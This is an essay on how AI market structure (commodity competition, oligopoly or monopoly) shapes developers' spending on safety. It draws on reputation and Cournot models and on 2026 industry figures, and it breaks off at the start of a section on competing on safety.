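# Commodity AI or monopoly AI: how market structure affects investment in safety

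## The argument and the economic ideas behind it

How much a company spends on making its AI safe depends partly on its market, because a developer with many close rivals has different reasons and means to spend than a monopoly does. A common view among people who worry about AI risk is that the monopoly would spend more. *What would be the consequences of commoditizing AI*, a short question post on the online forum LessWrong, states this view plainly. On this view, commoditizing AI would bring fierce competition, which would lead firms to cut corners on safety and other public goods, whereas "a monopoly would have more slack to care about those things".

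The poster found this convincing and guessed that it probably outweighs the other effects. The poster mentioned two of those effects. Commodity AI might lead to less research and development, and it might pass the economic gains to consumers instead of shareholders, which would limit inequality. Both would matter in an overall judgment of monopoly, but they are separate from safety.

The idea that monopolies have slack owes a lot to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. The post links to his talk "Competition is for Losers". Thiel told Knowledge at Wharton in *Peter Thiel's Notes on Startups* that the phrase began as a newspaper headline for a book excerpt. The excerpted chapter, Thiel's *All Happy Companies Are Different* (2014), compares Google with the restaurants of Mountain View, California. In Thiel's account, a restaurant with dozens of similar neighbours has to pay its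 staff the minimum wage and put a grandmother to work at the till, while Google is free to consider its workers and its effect on the world. "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money", Thiel writes. The chapter is advice for founders, and its evidence is mostly Google and its motto ("Don't be evil"), which Thiel admits is partly branding. It also claims only that monopolists can think about other things, which is weaker than claiming that they do.

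### Commodity, market power, rent, slack, externality

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, like wheat or crude oil. Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price and their margins shrink towards zero. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) applies this idea to AI models. If no developer can hold a lasting lead in performance, customers have no reason to pay more for one model than for another that does the same work, and when one seller lowers its price the others must follow. Kannegieter adds that customers who dislike one company's safety restrictions could switch to an equally good model without them, so commoditization would also weaken the effect of whatever safety work a company still did.

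Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost without losing most of its customers. A monopoly, a single seller with no close substitute, has the most. Thiel's figures for 2012 illustrate the range. U.S. airlines charged $178 for the average one-way trip and kept 37 cents of it as profit, about 0.2%, while Google kept 21% of its revenue.

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what is needed to keep a firm and its capital in the business. In the textbook case of perfect competition, firms earn no rent, because any rent attracts new sellers, who push the price down until the rent is gone. A firm with no rent can still pay its staff and give its investors an ordinary return, but it has no money left over after that.

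Slack means resources that managers can spend without endangering the firm's survival or market position. It usually comes from rent, though shareholders may claim the money before managers can spend it.

"Slack" has a second sense in this debate. The LessWrong poster suspected that the answers might be in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), where "slack" means something closer to a head start. Bostrom imagines a developer whose system works but needs six more months of work before it can be controlled reliably. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can take the six months, but one only a month ahead would lose first place by doing so, however much money it has. It is clearer to call this a lead and keep "slack" for spare resources.

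The last term is externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger not only drivers, who can buy another make next time, but also pedestrians, who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point to sexual images of real people made without their consent, where the victims bear costs that the price of the product leaves out. Courts and regulators can make the firm bear some of these costs through damages and fines, but Bengio and colleagues note that this is harder when the harm is spread thinly, comes late or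 is difficult to trace.

### Three kinds of safety investment

Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff that a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or size of harm from its AI. It includes at least three kinds of investment, which competition affects differently, although the argument about monopoly does not distinguish between them.

Competition can improve the kinds of safety that buyers want and can check. A bank choosing a customer-service chatbot, for example, can test how often each candidate gives made-up answers and pay more for the one that does so least. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which several firms, such as travel agencies, build on one provider's language model and lose reputation or pay penalties when it misbehaves. Each firm's safety spending lowers its own costs and helps it take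 sales from the others, so the firms generally spend more on safety than they would if they were maximizing their joint profit. But competition also reduces the profits that fund this spending, and in the model each firm's own safety investment target falls as the number of firms grows. The language model's provider may spend too little on safety because its fees do not capture the full value of its safety work to the firms. These results apply to accidents that cause losses for the sellers, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

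Buyers want other kinds of safety but cannot check for them. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not pay extra for safety, even if they would with better information. They can wait to see which products cause accidents, but waiting is poor protection against an irreversible accident.

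Other safety work mainly protects outsiders. A developer might spend months testing whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, but most customers have little reason to pay for this testing because it doesn't make the model better at their emails and spreadsheets. Better information does not solve this problem, because a customer could read the full test results and still prefer the cheaper model. This category also includes public-good safety, whose benefits go largely to outsiders and rivals. The standard example is published research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), which any competitor can use for free.

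The boundaries are not sharp, because a large enough disaster would hit customers and the company as well as everyone else. But one customer's purchase barely changes the chance of a disaster, so that danger will have little effect on what the customer is willing to pay.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, makes the distinction differently. He had written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety, and a reader objected that makers of cars and baby products compete by advertising safety. Dafoe replied that "safety" in this debate is best understood as a residual, meaning what remains after subtracting the safety that also improves performance. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product, so a developer under pressure will do it anyway. A three-month delay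 for further testing usually doesn't help sales. This definition excludes most visible safety, because it helps to win customers, and leaves hidden safety and the protection of outsiders in dispute.

The definition makes the argument easier to defend, but it narrows the claim from "competition reduces safety" to "competition reduces the safety that does not help a firm compete", which is close to true by definition. How much safety is of this kind, and whether a monopolist would pay for it, remain open questions.

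### Price pressure and the pressure to be first

"Competition" in this debate can mean two different pressures. In price competition, a firm wins customers by charging less, and it cuts safety to save money. In a race to be first, the reward depends on reaching a capability or a market before rivals, and a firm cuts safety to save time. Wheat farmers, for example, compete hard on price but don't race to be first, while two drug companies seeking the same patent race each other for years before either has a product to sell.

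Askell and colleagues contrast the effects of a price war with those of a race to the bottom on safety. A price war hurts the firms in it but mostly benefits consumers, who pay less. A race to the bottom may leave all the firms with riskier systems than any of them wanted, and the public bears the risk. (The contrast is slightly too sharp, since a price war can also lead firms to cut safety measures that customers can't see.) Their worry about racing depends on a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in market share or profit from deploying before others, and they note that AI may not have one.

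An industry can also move from one pressure to the other. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI companies, which now compete on capability, could end up competing on price if progress slows. This could happen because customers can switch easily and rivals can train their models on the outputs of better ones.

The case for monopoly can rest solely on the race between firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a forum post about an earlier model of this sort, concluded that "we should hope for a monopoly on AI". Without appealing to profit margins, the reader argued that fewer teams would mean less danger and that the largest team would lose least by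 taking care.

A monopoly might free a company from the fear of losing sales to rivals and also give it spare money. These often occur together, but a company can have one without the other. For example, a water company whose prices the government holds down to cost has no rivals but little spare money. Google has had search profits to spend on AI while facing strong rivals in AI.

The fear of losing sales can lead firms to neglect safety, but it also gives them a reason to take care. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would still have some. Even with money to spare and no fear of losing sales, such a company still leaves harm to outsiders out of its costs. For example, the pedestrian in front of the faulty Volkswagen would not be a customer even if Volkswagen were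 the only car maker.

### An example with numbers

Suppose two sellers offer AI services that buyers regard as identical. Each unit costs the seller 10, including an ordinary return for investors. Running the service accounts for 9 of this, and safety that buyers cannot see accounts for the other 1. Competition has driven the price down to 10, so neither seller earns any rent.

Now one seller drops the safety and charges 9.50. Buyers see the same service for 0.50 less and switch to this seller, which now makes 0.50 on each unit. Its careful rival can stay at 10 and sell nothing, keep its safety and match the price at a loss of 0.50 on every unit, or drop the safety too. Only the last option keeps it in business. The two then undercut each other until the price reaches 9. Both are then back to earning no rent, and neither provides the safety. Buyers pay 1 less than at the start, but the protection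 they lost may have been worth much more to them.

The result depends on whether buyers can see the safety and whether it protects them. If they could see it and valued it at 2, nobody would switch for the offer of 9.50, because they would save 0.50 but lose safety worth 2 to them. If it protected only outsiders, buyers would willingly switch even if they knew the seller had dropped it.

A monopolist with the same costs and a price of 15 would make 5 on each unit if it paid for safety and 6 if it didn't. Paying for safety would no longer threaten the business, so a monopolist that cared about safety could keep doing it. It could even triple its safety spending to 3 per unit and still make 3 on each, which neither of the competing sellers could do for long.

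But a monopolist still profits from dropping the safety, and by more than a competing seller does. The competing seller gained 0.50 a unit until its rival caught up, while the monopolist gains at least 1 a unit for as long as nobody notices. Monopoly removes the penalty for keeping the safety but not the incentive to drop it. If that 1 of spending would have prevented 3 of harm to outsiders, the 3 appears in nobody's accounts under either market structure.

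The example treats safety as a cost of each unit sold. This simplification matters for AI because much of the real safety work, such as testing a model before release, costs the same however many customers the model has.

### The argument as four premises

The conclusion that a monopoly would invest more in safety than a commodity market rests on four premises.

1. **AI is becoming a commodity.** Rival models are growing interchangeable to buyers, and margins are shrinking towards zero. One reply to the LessWrong post held that this was already true of the AI of its day, which companies like Google could give away because they earned their money elsewhere.
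2. **Thin margins cut safety.** Sellers with no rent drop whatever safety does not help them sell. The numbers above bear this out for hidden safety and for safety that protects outsiders, but not for safety that buyers can see and value.
3. **Rivalry to be first cuts safety further.** Developers that race each other save time on testing and control. This can happen whether or not AI is a commodity, and even among firms with plenty of money.
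4. **A monopolist would spend its slack on safety.** The LessWrong post and Thiel's chapter support only the weaker claim that it could. The monopolist charging 15 is free to pay for safety and makes more money if it does not, so this premise needs some further reason why the managers would choose to pay.

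## Is AI becoming a commodity?

If AI is becoming a commodity, the price of a given level of ability should be falling, rival models should perform about equally well, customers should switch easily, and sellers' margins should be thin. Only thin margins directly affect safety, because they leave a developer with no excess profit to spend on it. The other signs make thin margins more likely, but each can occur while margins remain high.

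### Falling prices

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023 and cut the price of generating text by 92% in under eighteen months, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Prices kept falling. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, an eighth of what its weaker predecessor o3 had cost earlier that year.

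But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, or for one company's range. The best models are still expensive, and their makers can hold prices in a way that sellers of a commodity such as wheat cannot. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its input price is the same as o3's, though it is far more capable.

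Discounting has reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen without them.

Token prices can fall without margins shrinking. If the cost of running a model falls as fast as its price, the seller keeps the same percentage margin, and it may earn more in total because customers buy more.

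### How far behind the followers are

In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. A year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from two models, the top-ranked model beat the fifth-ranked one only 57% of the time.

Open-weight models matter most to whether AI is becoming a commodity, because any company with the hardware can run the same model and sell access to it. These sellers can compete only on price and service. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long a frontier developer can charge extra for a new ability.

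The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed frontier between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

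These figures probably understate how far open models are behind. They measure how long ago a closed model reached the open model's score, and closed models can improve a lot in that time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June scored 60.

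The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, likely because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Many buyers don't need the best model. A company that wants its invoices sorted will take the cheapest model that sorts them correctly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's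 fortune. By contrast, they write, nobody used the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open model R1 for valuable work in January 2025, despite the excitement over the company.

### Distillation

One reason the followers stay close is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets examples of good answers to hard problems for the price of the tokens, while the leader had to spend heavily on research and computing power to produce them. So when a developer sells access to its best model, it also gives competitors some of the material they need to imitate it.

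Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

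The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted a US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement matters for commoditization because, if the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by policing who uses their models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

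### Market shares

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce. Google had 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By November 2025, Anthropic had 40% of what American businesses spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023, according to a Menlo Ventures survey. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number.

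Revenue gives a rough idea of the change in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter sales of $17.0 billion were larger than OpenAI's for all of 2025.

No leader has kept its customers so far, which suggests that switching is easy. Customers may still see the products as different, though. In a true commodity market, they would switch only for a better price. In the Menlo survey, Anthropic had 54% of spending on coding, and a customer who changes supplier to get better code is treating the models as different.

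### The case for concentration

Some economists and lawyers worry instead that AI will end up with very few sellers. Korinek and Vipra find significant economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale arise because a model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the training cost per user falls as the company gains users. Economies of scope arise because one general model can serve programmers, law firms and call centres, so a company can spread the training cost across all of them. Korinek and Vipra see a risk that the market will "tip", meaning that a small lead grows until one firm has most of the customers.

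The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Formally, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering all of the market's questions costs another $5 billion. One firm can serve the market for $6 billion, but two firms that split it spend $7 billion in total because each trains its own model. If competition then pushes the price down to the cost of answering questions, neither firm recovers its training costs.

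Feedback loops could add to this. A popular model collects more conversations to learn from, which makes it better and more popular. A developer can also use its best model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this second loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. (An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.) If the leaders' research keeps speeding up, a four-month lag will mean an ever larger difference in ability, and followers could drop out of contention even if they don't slow down.

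Goldstein and Salib reply that AI is not a natural monopoly, because high fixed costs produce a monopoly only if they are large compared with demand. By their figures, GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and several billion a year to run, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. A market of that size can pay for several training runs.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a firm can stay close to the frontier at low cost. Ability rises slowly with computing power, so a model trained with a small fraction of the leader's computing power is only somewhat worse. Training methods also improve, and they cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century. DeepSeek trained its V3 model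 for just over $5 million in late 2024, against more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible.

They think the data loop has lost most of its effect. Developers now improve their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which requires good problems more than millions of users. Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it, which supports their view.

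This is a good reply to the claim that AI will have a single seller, but a weaker one to the claim that it will have three or four. Frontier developers compete by spending more on research, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier grows with the market. If the number of customers doubles, research budgets may double too, leaving no room for more firms. The cheap entry that Goldstein and Salib describe is also behind the frontier. They accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for capabilities that no open-weight model yet has, but expect this advantage to be brief.

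### A market with three or four sellers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would probably have three or four main sellers, as cloud computing does, rather than become a monopoly or a commodity. He expects few competitors because entry takes so much money and skill, and he argued that someone who invested $100 billion to join them would mostly lower everyone's profits, including their own. In such a market, he said, "Margins are not astronomical, but they're not zero" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

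Amodei was describing what economists call a Cournot oligopoly. A few firms each choose how much capacity to build, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take all of it. Each firm holds back a little, because adding capacity lowers the price of everything it sells. But it ignores how the lower price hurts its rivals, so together the firms build more than a monopolist would. The price ends up above cost but below the monopoly level.

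Suppose a unit of AI service costs 10 to provide, as in the earlier example, and buyers will purchase Q units at a price of 40 − Q. A monopolist earns the most by selling 15 units at 25 each. With n identical firms, the Cournot price is 10 + 30/(n + 1), which is 20 for two firms, 17.50 for three and 16 for four. The price would fall to 11 only with 29 firms.

In the earlier example, two sellers were enough to drive the price down to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, which assumes that each seller could serve the whole market. The difference is therefore mostly about capacity. A company whose chips are all busy gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it would win.

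AI in 2026 looks closer to Cournot in this respect. Companies order computing power well in advance, and Amodei said that demand then determines how much of it serves customers and how much is left for research. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The sellers risk building too much. Prices collapsed after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when the industry's capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years.

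### What the accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, offers a way to check Amodei's account. According to the filing, the company's charter requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against a public benefit, so profit is not its only legal aim. The company added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, which Rijo (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

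| Anthropic, 2026 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing costs | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for a program that matches employees' donations, which came to $2.0 billion in the third quarter. The last row comes from the research firm Sacra, which warns that it is not a gross margin, because the computing costs include research as well as serving customers. The ratio would be higher if it counted only the computing used to serve customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic published its accounts.

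Commodity sellers do not usually earn margins like these. The margins are also higher than those Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, when many observers thought that AI companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Over two years, at least one frontier developer came to earn a healthy margin on each sale, even though the followers stayed close to the leaders and the price of a given ability collapsed.

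It is harder to say whether that margin counts as rent. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example. A company spends $1 billion training a model, which brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but that year the company also spends $10 billion training the next one, so it loses money overall. Amodei expects profits to appear once training budgets stop growing so fast. Patel objected that a developer that stopped training new models would have good margins for only about two months before its rivals passed it.

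If Patel is right, training the next model is part of the cost of staying in business. Economic rent is what remains after such costs, and Anthropic had none in the third quarter. It spent $9.9 billion on computing power and about $7.7 billion on everything else, against revenue of $17.0 billion. Without the donation charges, it would have kept about $1.4 billion. About half of the computing bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. So the shortage of computing power, which helps keep token prices up, also lets chip owners take a good part of the gain.

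Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, mostly raised from investors, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year. But it has also signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. This total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments, which is easy if growth continues but very hard if demand is close to its ceiling.

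Less is known about OpenAI's finances, but the writer Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. The loss could come from thin margins or from heavy spending on the next models, and these totals don't show which. Either way, OpenAI funded its work in 2025 with investors' money rather than economic rent.

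### Escaping the commodity trap

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think that the good margins on selling access to models won't last. They think this business meets the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well, because at least three companies make similarly capable frontier models at similar cost and can serve customers anywhere, and software that routes requests to any supplier has made switching almost free. They expect the shortage of computing power to pass, and the price of tokens to fall towards the cost of producing them once progress slows.

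They compare AI with six older industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity and airlines. Most of the companies that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, while their customers got most of the benefit. The partial exceptions are cloud computing and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes this pattern to regulation in several of the cases, which would make the comparison less worrying for AI companies.

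Amodei also uses the example of cloud computing, but he thinks cloud companies make money because entering the market is so expensive, even though their products are hardly different from one another. Narayanan and Kapur think it is because leaving is expensive for customers, who have signed long contracts and must pay fees to move their data out. If Amodei is right, AI companies can expect decent margins from selling models, but if Narayanan and Kapur are, the companies will have to find ways to lock their customers in.

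AI companies are already trying to keep customers from switching. An AI system that has built up a memory of a customer's documents, habits and procedures is hard to replace, even if the underlying model is not. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, works more like a colleague than a tool, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that a "digital worker" embedded in every team could become an employee that nobody can fire. Companies can also offer discounts for long commitments, or bundle AI into software that the customer already pays for, as Microsoft and Google do. Some users also grow attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, their protests led the company to bring it back.

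It is too early to know how well AI companies can lock in their customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers spend roughly nine times what they did a year before. Their use has grown enormously, but customers can spend more and still be free to leave. Buyers have noticed the risk of lock-in, and consultancies are warning them about it. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models.

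### The frontier and the models behind it

In late 2026, models some months behind the frontier are mostly a commodity. Several developers give them away, many companies can host them, and a buyer who is satisfied with one has little reason to pay more than the cost of running it. Frontier models mostly aren't a commodity, because only about three companies sell them, and customers can tell them apart and will pay extra for them. That market looks more like the oligopoly Amodei describes than like the market for wheat.

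The boundary between the two keeps moving. An ability that only the leaders can sell this spring will be available from anyone by the autumn, so a frontier developer needs new models to maintain its margin. It therefore fits neither half of the argument about monopoly well. It can pay for safety work that buyers can't see without going under, as a commodity seller would, but it lacks a monopolist's freedom to spend because so much of its income goes into staying ahead.

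How long this lasts depends largely on the pace of progress. If progress slows, the followers will catch up, and the frontier companies will be selling a commodity unless they have locked in their customers by then. If AI speeds up its own development and the leaders keep the benefit to themselves, the gap could widen until the followers can no longer compete. Alternatively, as Amodei mentioned to Patel, the ability to make AI models might spread to everyone once AI models can build them, which would turn AI into a commodity along with most of the rest of the economy.

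## Do buyers pay for safety?

In the earlier example of two identical AI services, both sellers dropped their safety measures because buyers couldn't see them, and buyers never found out. Real buyers sometimes find out, from an accident or a news story, and some of them leave. The fear of losing them can keep a seller from neglecting safety even if nobody can inspect its product beforehand. But this works only if the seller profits from those customers, since otherwise it loses nothing when they leave. Thin margins therefore limit what a seller can spend on safety and reduce what it would lose by neglecting it.

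### The price of honesty

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) and Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) work out how profitable honest selling must be to keep sellers from cheating. In both models, customers can't judge quality before they buy, so they rely on the seller's record. Klein and Leffler make reputation as powerful as they can by assuming that if a seller cheats one customer, every customer hears about it and stops buying from that seller. They also assume that no court will enforce the seller's promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, so only the fear of losing sales keeps quality up.

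Suppose a unit of AI service costs 10 to provide, of which 2 pays for safety that customers want but can't inspect, such as protection for the documents they upload. The seller charges 10 plus a premium, m, and sells the same amount every year. If it secretly drops the safety, it saves s = 2 on each unit for T years, until customers find out and all leave.

Let V be the value today of receiving 1 every year from now on, at an interest rate of r. The same income starting T years from now is worth less, V/(1 + r)ᵀ. By cheating, the seller gives up its premium from year T onwards, which is worth mV/(1 + r)ᵀ. In exchange it gets the saving for the first T years, which is worth sV − sV/(1 + r)ᵀ. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

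mV/(1 + r)ᵀ ≥ sV − sV/(1 + r)ᵀ

Multiply both sides by (1 + r)ᵀ and divide by V, and the condition becomes:

m ≥ ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1) × s

At an interest rate of 10%, the seller needs a premium of 0.20 if customers find out after one year, 0.66 if they take three years, and 3.19 if they take ten. In the one-year case, the premium equals the interest on the 2 that the seller could have kept. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest treatment.

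In a pure commodity market the premium is zero, so the condition fails no matter how quickly customers find out about cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms selling at the competitive price will always cheat. Sensible customers expect this and pay only for the quality they can check. As a result, nobody gets the extra safety, even if every customer would gladly have paid the extra 2 for it.

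Some faults stay hidden long after the sale. An earlier draft, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example. If customers have a chance d of noticing the fault in any given year, the premium must be at least rs/d. In the example, the minimum premium is 2 if that chance is one in ten and 20 if it is one in a hundred, so in the second case a service that costs 10 would have to sell for 30. The monopolist in the earlier Cournot example charged 25 for a service that cost 10, so even it would profit from dropping safety that was this hard to observe.

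Protection against rare disasters is often hard to observe. A developer could neglect it for years, and its reputation would suffer only after the first disaster. Even then, customers have to know which developer to blame. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry, and each firm bears only a small part of the damage it does. Customers could easily have this problem with software that passes requests to several companies' models.

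### How much margin is enough

For faults that customers notice within a few years, the premium that keeps a seller honest is small compared with an oligopoly's margin. In the Cournot example, where a unit also cost 10, four sellers charged 16. Their margin of 6 is about nine times the 0.66 needed when customers take three years to notice a fault. Even with 40 sellers, the margin would be 0.73, just above the 0.66 needed. So sellers need some margin to provide this kind of safety, but not a monopoly. Shapiro shows that even a seller with no market power can earn a premium from a good reputation.

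The relevant margin is the gap between the price and the costs a seller could avoid by shutting down. Those costs exclude money already spent on things with no resale value, such as a brand, because shutting down would not recover it. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) describes a market where sellers earn no rent because the price equals average cost, but the price is still higher than the cost of producing one more unit. No seller cuts its price, because customers would take the cut as a sign of low quality.

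Frontier developers are in a similar position. Anthropic earned no economic rent in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue was well above its cost of serving customers. That gap slightly overstates what it would lose if its customers left, because it could also stop paying to train the next model. Most of the loss would be profit it expects in later years. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm needs a smaller premium, because more of its sales lie ahead. If sales in the example grow by 5% a year, the premium in the three-year case falls from 0.66 to 0.30.

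A firm with a short future has much less reason to be careful. If everyone knows when it will close, it will cheat in its last year, so customers won't pay for quality that year. That leaves the firm nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler add that reputation can still work if nobody knows the closing date. But a company that will probably fail soon won't care much about its reputation.

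A company whose sales are temporarily high is also tempted to cut quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, finds that the premium needed to prevent this rises in proportion to the ratio of a firm's highest possible sales to its expected sales. A developer that has the best model now but expects to be overtaken soon has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety while it has the most customers.

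Companies that sell access to open-weight models probably have the least to lose from a damaged reputation, because they offer the same models as their competitors at close to cost. One of them could quietly run a compressed version of a model or skimp on data protection. The reputation model therefore supports the premise that thin margins reduce safety at the commodity end of the AI market, but supports it much less at the frontier.

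### Whether competition removes the premium

A premium attracts new sellers, who would normally compete it away by charging less. Klein and Leffler argue that this premium survives because customers know that anyone who charges less than the honest price will cheat. New sellers instead compete by spending money they can't get back, on advertising or luxurious shopfronts for example, until the premium is only an ordinary return on that spending. In Shapiro's version, which also allows both free entry and good quality, a newcomer first has to sell a good product at the price of a bad one, and the later premium makes up for this early loss.

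Kranton disagrees. A seller that cheats gains the cost it saves, which doesn't depend on its price this year. The prospect of future profits keeps it honest. So a seller could cut its price for one year, win customers that it expects to keep, and have even more reason than before to serve them well. Rational customers would therefore believe its promise of quality. But if all its rivals do the same, the premium disappears, and so does the quality it supported. Kranton notes that Shapiro avoids this result by assuming that customers distrust every cheap newcomer, and that Shapiro admits these expectations are "not fully rational".

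Which side is right depends on whether customers who come for a discount stay afterwards. Many AI buyers can switch to the cheapest supplier at any time, so a price cut brings a seller few lasting customers and does little to make its promises believable, which favours Klein and Leffler. But if AI systems become hard to replace because they have learned a customer's documents and habits, companies will have good reason to sell cheaply now and keep the customers for years, as Kranton describes. Lock-in, which AI companies want in order to escape thin margins, could therefore also start a price war for new customers.

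Kranton proposes that industry associations set quality standards and punish members who break them. Shapiro finds that a legal minimum standard also helps, because it limits how much a seller can save by cheating. If the law required half of the hidden safety in the example, cheating would save 1 instead of 2, and an honest seller would need only half the premium.

### Competing on safety

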